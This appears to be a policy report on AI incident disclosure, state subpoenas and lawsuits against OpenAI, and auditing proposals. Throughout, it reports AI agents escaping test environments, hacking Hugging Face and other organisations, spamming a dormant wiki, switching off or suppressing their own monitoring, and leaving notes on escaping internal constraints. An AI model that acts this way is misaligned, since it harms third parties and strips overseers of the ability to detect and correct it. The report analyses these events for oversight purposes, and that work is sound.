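| Three breaches (Anthropic) | Before late July | Review after 21 July | Unclear | 30 July | Voluntary, after OpenAI's disclosure |
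| May incident (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed in September | Unclear |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Weeks before September, according to anonymous sources | Unclear | Researchers, 4 September; OpenAI, 5 September | Outside researchers and the press |
| SEC and Census Bureau websites (OpenAI) | Unclear | Internal review | By early October, to affected organisations | Late September | Voluntary, during a state investigation |

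No incident-reporting law is known to have compelled any disclosure in the table. SB 53 did not prompt the Hugging Face disclosure, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the later Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. The dates when governments were notified are the hardest to establish, because a company usually dates its public announcement but can tell an official privately and never publish when.

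OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, twelve days after the hacking began but only one day after it made the connection. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. If it had missed the attack or kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken longer to look for the cause in its own tests.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its past cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the infrastructure of three organisations. It published the result on 30 July, nine days after the announcement. Anthropic could easily have met the 15-day limit, because it found the breaches only during this review. A shorter deadline would have changed nothing, but a legal duty to search old logs after a serious incident elsewhere in the industry could have uncovered such cases.

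The Australian case took much longer, at 84 days from 18 June to 10 September, more than five times California's ordinary limit. Google's case took at least 93 days, counting from the last day of May to the first day of September. A company may have been unaware of the problem for most of that time, so the delay alone does not show concealment. Officials need the date of discovery to tell whether a company was slow to detect a problem or slow to disclose it.

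The clearest case of outsiders forcing a disclosure involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents there and published their findings. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

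How OpenAI had handled the matter before then is disputed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*, two anonymous people told Reuters that the company had learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication.

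The last row covers government bodies that were affected directly. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and by the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a spokesperson as saying OpenAI had notified affected organisations. Such a notice goes to whoever runs the website and may never reach an official comparing incidents across the industry.

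### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, it promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned model behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what the model's developers or users intended. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September and disclosed the incidents at the two US agencies the following week.

A company can write such rules faster than a legislature and include near misses that the law leaves out, but it can also change them whenever it likes. As with OpenAI's older safety promises, California could enforce these rules directly under SB 53 only if OpenAI had included them in its designated framework.

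Voluntary disclosure also penalises openness, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as Arnold and Llerena point out. OpenAI's spokesman made a similar complaint when California sued the company in November, telling US media that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). A disclosure duty that applied equally to all developers would weaken that objection.

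### Who wanted the threshold changed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though he did not regard the work as finished. By September his emphasis had shifted to SB 1047. He told Mission Local he believed that bill would have covered the intrusion because it could have applied in several ways.

Wiener's claim is plausible but can't be tested, because SB 1047 never took effect. The bill would also have required annual audits, which might have revealed weak test security before July. Auditors might or might not have found the particular weakness that the agents exploited. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the bill could have led developers to take more precautions against loss of control.

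Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism, saying that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But Cal OES has no general power to broaden the definition of an incident by regulation, so updating it requires a new statute. The agency's spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, since the state does not need a report every time an employee opens a fraudulent email, but it does not explain why the act should exclude an attack on another company by a developer's own AI agents.

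On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to broaden the disclosure duty. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent intrusions. He thus accepted that the existing threshold was too high to cover the cases that had alarmed the public.

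On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team had already called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company had lobbied against the legislation a year earlier.

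The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that it meant behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A duty to monitor could uncover events that a reporting deadline would not.

OpenAI's description of a serious incident would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the German wiki case, where the agents filled a dormant site with posts but are not known to have obtained confidential information. It would also not cover an agent that deceived OpenAI's staff or sabotaged research inside the company, since no third party would be involved. If California required reports only of incidents that fit this description, developers could still withhold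 some warning signs.

OpenAI may also have a commercial motive for asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from newer competitors. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura still accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. His objection is weaker if the new duties apply only above SB 53's compute threshold, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably pay for staff to monitor the results.

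### A lower threshold and a shorter deadline

The panel Newsom appointed published its recommendations on 18 November. The panel recommended that California expand incident reporting, cut the 15-day limit to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The governor's announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

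Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December, so the original definition and deadlines still applied in early December. Shortly before the panel reported, Ziosi and co-authors had also advised California to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold by removing the requirement for harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, says three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident would require no injury or damage: unauthorised access to model weights, deception that subverts a developer's controls, and loss of control. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, though lawyers could still dispute what "loss of control" means.

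To avoid making the whole duty depend on such terms, Arnold and Llerena go further and propose that developers report events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would cover more cases but require developers to guess what would surprise officials. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by listing events that auditors can verify, such as an agent entering a computer system without the system owner's permission.

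A broader rule would send more trivial reports to an agency that may have few people to read them, but near misses are still worth collecting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes events that could have caused harm in its definition of incidents, along with those that did. Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving urgent deadlines for the most severe cases to manage the volume. For other cases, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem, or combine minor events in a periodic report.

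### How many reports California has received

Cal OES's webpage *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially, but the agency has not published a count of them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

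The first official figures should come in Cal OES's first annual summary, which the state's register of agency reports lists as due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Cal OES must anonymise and combine the information before sending it to the legislature and the governor. The summary will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

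If the summary records no incidents, readers won't be able to tell why from that figure alone. Nothing may have met the definition, or developers may have missed incidents that did, decided that a borderline event didn't qualify, or broken the law. Even an accurate count could leave out every intrusion in the table above. The summary would be more useful if it included the number of near misses that developers considered and decided not to report, but SB 53 doesn't require them to keep a list of these for the state.

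### The incidents nobody noticed

The known cases were easy to notice. Hugging Face's defenders had a good chance of spotting an intruder that took thousands of hacking actions in a few days, and 17,000 posts stood out on a wiki that had averaged two edits a year. Ten posts on a busy forum might have gone unnoticed. Case reports therefore overrepresent the agents that leave the most traces, and a government that designed its rules around these cases alone could be unprepared for incidents that are harder to detect.

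A developer's silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. In July KQED named Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had disclosed no similar events, and warned that such events might still have occurred. Meta disclosed breaches within days. Google's incident had already occurred in May, but the company did not confirm it until September.

No one can compare developers' safety from their incident totals. California's attorney general has referred to 80 known incidents at OpenAI, while Anthropic initially disclosed three breaches. Even if both companies searched their logs equally well, OpenAI may have run more agents or used a broader definition of an incident. For example, a company that recorded 80 incidents in eight million agent runs would have a recorded rate of one in 100,000, while a company that recorded three in 30,000 runs would have a rate ten times higher.

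Officials could estimate how many incidents were missed if they received reports from two independent sources. Suppose a developer's monitors detect 40 incidents in a year, and outside victims report ten involving the same developer's agents. If four of those ten are also on the developer's list, its monitors seem to catch about 40 per cent of incidents. The total would be about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 46 different incidents, so about 54 would be on neither list.

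That estimate assumes that developers and victims notice incidents independently. But a noisy attack is easier for both to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping and some animals are easier to catch than others.

California has part of what such a comparison needs, because victims can report incidents through Cal OES's portal. But the agency has to review only developers' reports, and a victim may not know whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face could report on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI did not publicly identify the agents as its own until five days later.

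## Investigations: what subpoenas and binding questions added to the reports

An investigator can ask a developer about incidents that no reporting law covers, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did in the autumn of 2026. According to the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November, the company told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The allegations remain unproven. Outsiders can see what the state asked for, but they can't check what it claims to have learned until a court rules or the documents become public.

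### California's inquiry

Other states acted before California. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A letter like this makes any later deletion hard to excuse, but it doesn't make a company hand anything over. Pennsylvania's attorney general, a member of the group, described the experimental model as "released" in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, when OpenAI had been testing it internally. Officials who depend on public accounts can easily get such details wrong.

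Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At a conference that month, he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His investigative subpoena to OpenAI came on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. That was 71 days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also places the subpoena in September, although some accounts date it to October.

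By then OpenAI had begun to disclose more incidents voluntarily. It announced six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It promised the same day to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The state wanted to know about the incidents OpenAI had not announced.

California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*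 reports that Bonta said at a press conference that the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents.

A partial answer after 47 days does not prove obstruction. Companies often negotiate over how much a subpoena covers, and OpenAI may have good reasons to redact details that would help an attacker. But a company that has already counted its incidents should be able to list their dates fairly quickly. If the state's account is right, OpenAI did not provide even basic details for many of the incidents.

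The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the same information. In a civil case, each side can demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which could bring in evidence from current or former employees.

### The 80 incidents and the 27

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time Bonta sued. California says the larger total also exceeds what outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. If all 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of, leaving at least 53 undisclosed.

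That calculation assumes both figures count the same kind of event. The larger one covers losses of control during testing, so it may exclude some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed. If seven of the 27 happened outside testing, for example, only 20 would be among the 80, and at least 60 would be undisclosed.

It is also unclear what counts as a loss of control. The introduction to Bonta's complaint gives the figure without defining the term. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his office also described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". These terms differ in meaning, since an agent that connects to the internet during an offline test has escaped its limits but has not necessarily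 attacked anyone.

Bonta's wording suggests that the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, even though about 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in it. IBTimes UK describes a much smaller episode from the complaint, in which an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. If that is also one incident, the total counts both events equally. Officials would need to know at least each incident's date, the systems involved and the damage to judge how serious the 80 incidents were as a group.

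The gap between 27 and 80 therefore does not prove that OpenAI concealed serious attacks. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the company may still have been investigating others. But the total came out only through the state's questions. The public could not have learned it from OpenAI's announcements, and no reporting law is known to have required the company to provide it.

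Even this figure may be too low, because a subpoena can obtain only the records a company has. NPR reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If an agent disabled the monitor before it left its test environment, OpenAI could answer every question honestly and still leave that escape out of its count.

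### Consumer law instead of SB 53

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which lets a public official ask a court to end a harm or danger to the community at large. The complaint's title page and introduction do not cite SB 53.

SB 53 could still play a part in the case. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, California can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. It could argue, for example, that a misleading statement about catastrophic risk violated SB 53 and was therefore also an unlawful business practice. The main claims do not depend on this argument, however, and an official had already told legislators that SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported.

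Consumer law also lets the state rely on promises that SB 53 may not cover. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but California can still argue that OpenAI misled the public by promising monitoring it did not set up.

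The state can argue much of this without an agreed safety test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight. A court can compare the exact wording of those assurances with the company's monitoring logs. If nobody was watching the agents for several days, the models' scores on a hacking benchmark don't matter. OpenAI could reply that its assurances were more limited than the state claims, and a judge could settle that by reading them.

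Other allegations will be harder to prove. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is very different from missing one, and internal messages could show whether, for example, a manager told the team to carry on after an engineer reported an escape, or an alert went to an inbox that nobody read. The claim about the 80 incidents may be among the easiest to prove, since the state says that OpenAI admitted it to the attorney general's office.

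Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

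The court may need technical standards when it decides on a remedy. An order to test models "safely" would raise disputes about what is safe enough, so a narrower order would be easier to enforce. In the 20 September episode, OpenAI allegedly detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. A judge could order OpenAI to install an automatic stop for such cases, and an inspector could verify the stop without having to measure how dangerous the model is.

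#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out his company for an industry-wide problem. He said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so. He also pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. In the statements news outlets quoted, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why OpenAI had publicly reported fewer incidents.

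His complaint about being singled out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have entered, but of the three, California has announced a total only for OpenAI. Other developers' failures do not show that OpenAI's statements about its own tests were true. They matter mainly for policy, because no one can tell from questioning one company whether its record is worse than its competitors'.

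OpenAI's published reports are also a better defense against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of withholding evidence, because the company chose what they covered and, as METR's investigation showed, could limit what outside reviewers examined. A state that asks for the full list of incidents is entitled to ask about the cases a company left out of its reports.

### Alabama's 16 requests

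The clearest example of what an investigator can ask comes from Alabama. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced his inquiry on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). His office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law, so Alabama did not need a special law on frontier AI to send it.

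The table compares some of these requests with the contents of an incident report under SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 incident report | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Those meeting the definition of a critical safety incident | The July intrusion, and any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model or agent |
| What happened | The date and a short statement | All documents on the intrusion and the tests that led to it |
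| How OpenAI found out | Not required | All material on its discovery or awareness |
| Safety measures | Not required | A detailed description and supporting documents |
| Damage | No separate account required | Documents sufficient to establish everyone's losses |
| Staff warnings | Not required | The name of everyone who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, with the documents |

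Alabama's definition of relevant incidents avoids the main weakness of California's, which is that OpenAI would have to decide whether an intrusion had "materially increased catastrophic risk" before disclosing it. Under Alabama's definition, OpenAI would only have to establish that a model or agent had entered a system without authorisation, which two auditors could usually confirm from the same logs.

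The request about discovery could help settle when OpenAI knew it had a problem. According to Bonta's complaint, the company claims it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Yet OpenAI's own timeline includes an internal security incident on 5 July, several days before the agents began hacking on the open internet. Both could be true if staff thought they had an ordinary outage. The alerts, messages and meeting notes from those days would show what staff believed, whereas an incident report might contain only one date.

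Marshall's staff also tried to prevent evasive answers. They defined the July intrusion partly by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so the company could not narrow the inquiry by editing the post. They asked for every earlier version of each document, including drafts. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must list any document it withholds as legally privileged, such as a lawyer's advice, and explain the claim. The people who compile the response must also submit a sworn statement, called an affidavit, which can make them personally liable if they lie.

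Some of the requests follow up press reports. One asks for all material on agents that, according to Reuters, had left notes apparently meant for future versions of themselves. Some of the notes reportedly explained how agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints. An investigator can add a question about this as soon as the subject comes up, whereas a standard reporting form written in 2025 is unlikely to have included one.

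But the breadth of the subpoena could make the answers hard to use. Marshall asked for "all materials relating in any way" to certain hacking evaluations, which could include a huge number of logs. If an official spent two minutes on each of the 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack, reading them would take about 587 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. The state would also need someone who could interpret them. A request for a table of incidents with dates, affected systems and methods of detection would produce less evidence but could be useful within days.

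Marshall does not appear to have published OpenAI's answers, so his subpoena is good evidence of how precisely a government can question a developer, but not of what he learned. The subpoena probably contributed little to the technical and independent reports on the attack, which were published on 26 August, only two days after he announced the inquiry. Work on them must already have been well advanced.

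### Questions that do not depend on an incident

The inquiries in California and Alabama began after the attack became public. States had already used similar powers on other subjects. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of several states, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An unnamed source said it covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, among other matters. Consumer-protection powers are broad enough for officials to question a developer before an agent escapes, but they need some reason to do so.

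Since August 2026, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline. If a provider gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it as heavily as for breaking the Act's safety duties. Such a fine gives a large developer a much stronger reason to answer carefully than a penalty of a few thousand dollars would.

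Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even if no incident has occurred. It can do this to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when a provider's documents do not give it enough information. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

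The power to evaluate a model depends more on mature tests than the power to ask questions does. Suppose a provider reports that its model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts at a hacking task, and the AI Office, using better software tools, finds a rate of 40 per cent. The provider could argue that the Office's set-up was unrealistic, and no agreed standard would settle the dispute. But if the Office asks how many attempts the provider made and finds that the answer left out half of them, the false answer is a violation even if experts still disagree about how to run the test.

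The AI Act may also be less useful for incidents inside a company. Its duties mainly concern models that providers place on the EU market, so a developer could dispute a demand about a research model it never plans to release. At least one model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased at the time. A US attorney general acting under consumer law does not face that objection, because the claim can rest on what the company told its customers about its research.

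OpenAI and its competitors also face an industry-wide probe by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency) and a Senate inquiry, and Australia's parliament held a hearing on 6 October. By California's count, OpenAI's public total was still 27 in mid-November, so none of these had made the larger figure public by then. In a parliamentary hearing, members can ask executives follow-up questions in public, but they can seldom check the answers against logs while the witness is in the room.

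An industry-wide probe, unlike California's case, would let an agency compare developers. It could ask each one how many times its agents had entered a system without permission since January 2026, and how much of their activity it had monitored. This would also address OpenAI's objection to being singled out. The agency would have to use the same definition for every company, or the totals would be as hard to compare as the 80 and the 27.

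### Delay and candour

Investigations are slow compared with the events they examine. The agents' activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. California filed its lawsuit 126 days after the hacking ended, and said it still lacked details of most of the incidents. A subpoena also does not stop a company from continuing its work. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI ended a pause in training its most capable models on 1 October, one day after Bonta served his subpoena.

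The delay matters a great deal when officials need to warn other potential victims, but less when they want to establish responsibility or write a better law. A short incident report within 48 hours could help a website owner block an ongoing attack, while a complete set of internal emails six months later could not. Reporting requirements and investigative powers also work better together, because an early report with a date and a list of affected systems gives investigators something specific to ask about.

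An investigation may discourage the openness it depends on. Alabama is seeking the name of every OpenAI employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Those employees may be the best witnesses, and their warnings could show that managers knew about a danger. But an engineer who expects to be named may raise the next concern by phone instead of in writing, or not at all. California alleges that OpenAI was already discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If that is true, investigators have more reason both to contact employees directly and to keep their names confidential.

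Companies face a similar choice about what to publish. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own disclosures in his complaint, including its October report on agents that disabled monitoring and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A competitor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to do such research, or at least not to publish it. They could also conclude that publishing is safer, because the allegation that attracted the most attention concerned incidents OpenAI had not disclosed. Their conclusion probably depends on whether the court treats the published incidents more leniently than the withheld ones.

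Legislators could influence that choice by limiting penalties for incidents a company reports promptly and keeping full penalties for concealment. Kolt and colleagues proposed such legal protection for developers' reports in 2024. It would have to leave victims free to sue, or a developer could avoid paying for damage by reporting it. It would also have to exclude reports made only after an investigator had started asking questions, since by then the company would have little left to disclose voluntarily.

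## Expert reviews: how reports could be checked before standards exist

Subpoenas are usually issued after something has gone wrong. For routine checks, experts and legislators propose protecting employees who speak up, inspecting records, requiring independent audits and placing outside evaluators inside companies. Any of these could show what a developer did, but none can yet show that a model is safe, because that requires tests that experts trust. Governments have barely tried these methods on AI developers, so the case for each rests mostly on argument, forecasts and comparisons with other industries.

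### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell officials that a safety test lasted only two days, or that an engineer switched off a monitor before a training run. Officials can check such claims now, because the employee can usually say which log or message to ask for. The employee may also believe that the model could help someone build a weapon. They may be better informed about this than an official, but another expert could still disagree.

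SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public. These employees can sue on their own behalf, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), whereas only the attorney general can enforce the act's reporting duties. According to Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the employee must show that a violation is more likely than not, and the company must then prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

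The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before they passed the bill. This gap is significant because a biologist on a three-week contract to test a model may know better than anyone how little time the company allowed. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in November 2026 want the state to close it.

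Outsiders can't tell how well the channel works, since California exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. Officials also can't rely on it for regular checks, because a year without reports could mean that the company behaved well, that its staff didn't notice a problem, or that they didn't want to risk their jobs.

### Records and inspections

An inspector can compare a developer's report with its raw records without judging the quality of its tests. Suppose a developer logs 2,000 attempts at a hacking task and omits 5 per cent of them from its report. An inspector picks 60 attempts at random from the log and looks for each one in the report. The chance of catching at least one omission is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If the developer had omitted only 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent, and the inspector would need a larger sample.

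Checking a report against the developer's test log works only if the log is complete and the company can't edit it before the inspector arrives. A law could require developers to keep test logs for several years and to send the state a digital fingerprint of each file on the day they create it. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.

SB 53 requires a developer to keep unredacted copies of its published documents, but not the logs behind them. It does not give Cal OES the right to inspect the copies or the logs.

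CalMatters reports that Newsom's experts want developers to start disclosing how much computing power they use to automate AI development. An inspector could check the reported amount against the logs of computing jobs, once officials had defined which jobs count as automating AI development.

### Two kinds of audit

Auditors can determine whether a company followed its own procedure. They can also assess whether that procedure would detect a dangerous model, which is much harder.

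| Subject | Did the company follow its procedure? | Would the procedure detect danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test | Did the ten promised virologists take part, and for how long? | Could ten virologists find what a determined attacker would find? |
| Hacking test | Did testers make all 500 attempts with the safeguards off? | Would 500 attempts bring out the model's full ability? |
| Monitoring | Did the monitor run throughout training? | Would it notice an agent that hides its actions? |
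| Release decision | Did managers apply the published threshold? | Is a model below the threshold safe to release? |

An auditor can check the procedure using contracts, logs and interviews, but needs to know how much the test misses to check whether it detects danger. The auditor could give the company's testers a model with a dangerous skill hidden in it and see whether they find it. But if they found it in seven trials out of ten, there would be no agreed standard for deciding whether that was good enough.

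#### Illinois

From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these audits. Auditors will get access to all the materials they reasonably need. They must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over those controls. They must also describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

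Most of this concerns procedure, so Illinois does not have to wait for better safety tests. Such an audit might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required. An auditor would have seen OpenAI's internal messages and framework, and would have had to record any material deviation from the framework and OpenAI's reason for it. But with one audit a year, that record could have come many months after the release.

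The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the full audit reports, while the public gets only a high-level summary from the developer. Auditors may also disagree about what "substantially complied" means, such as whether a missed monthly test is a small lapse or a material deviation.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a similar rule. It would have required yearly audits of whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol, with the results going to the attorney general. Lawmakers dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, when they narrowed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In February 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said audit rules could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump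 Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

#### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and SB 813 lets the state recognise those with more expertise as independent verification organisations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

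Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, from 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. In each report, they must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

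Verification organisations must also show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, which moves them towards the harder kind of audit. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising these organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

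Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage careful audits, but it also gives developers a reason to look for lenient auditors.

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", without common procedures, rules of conduct or enough resources for complex audits. These groups represent companies that would pay for audits, but they are right that standards for judging safety tests are missing. Their objection is weaker against audits that check whether a developer followed its own procedures. An accountant who has checked whether a bank followed its own lending rules already knows how to sample records, interview staff and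 trace a decision to the person who made it, but would need technical help to read an AI developer's logs.

#### Proposals for a verdict on safety

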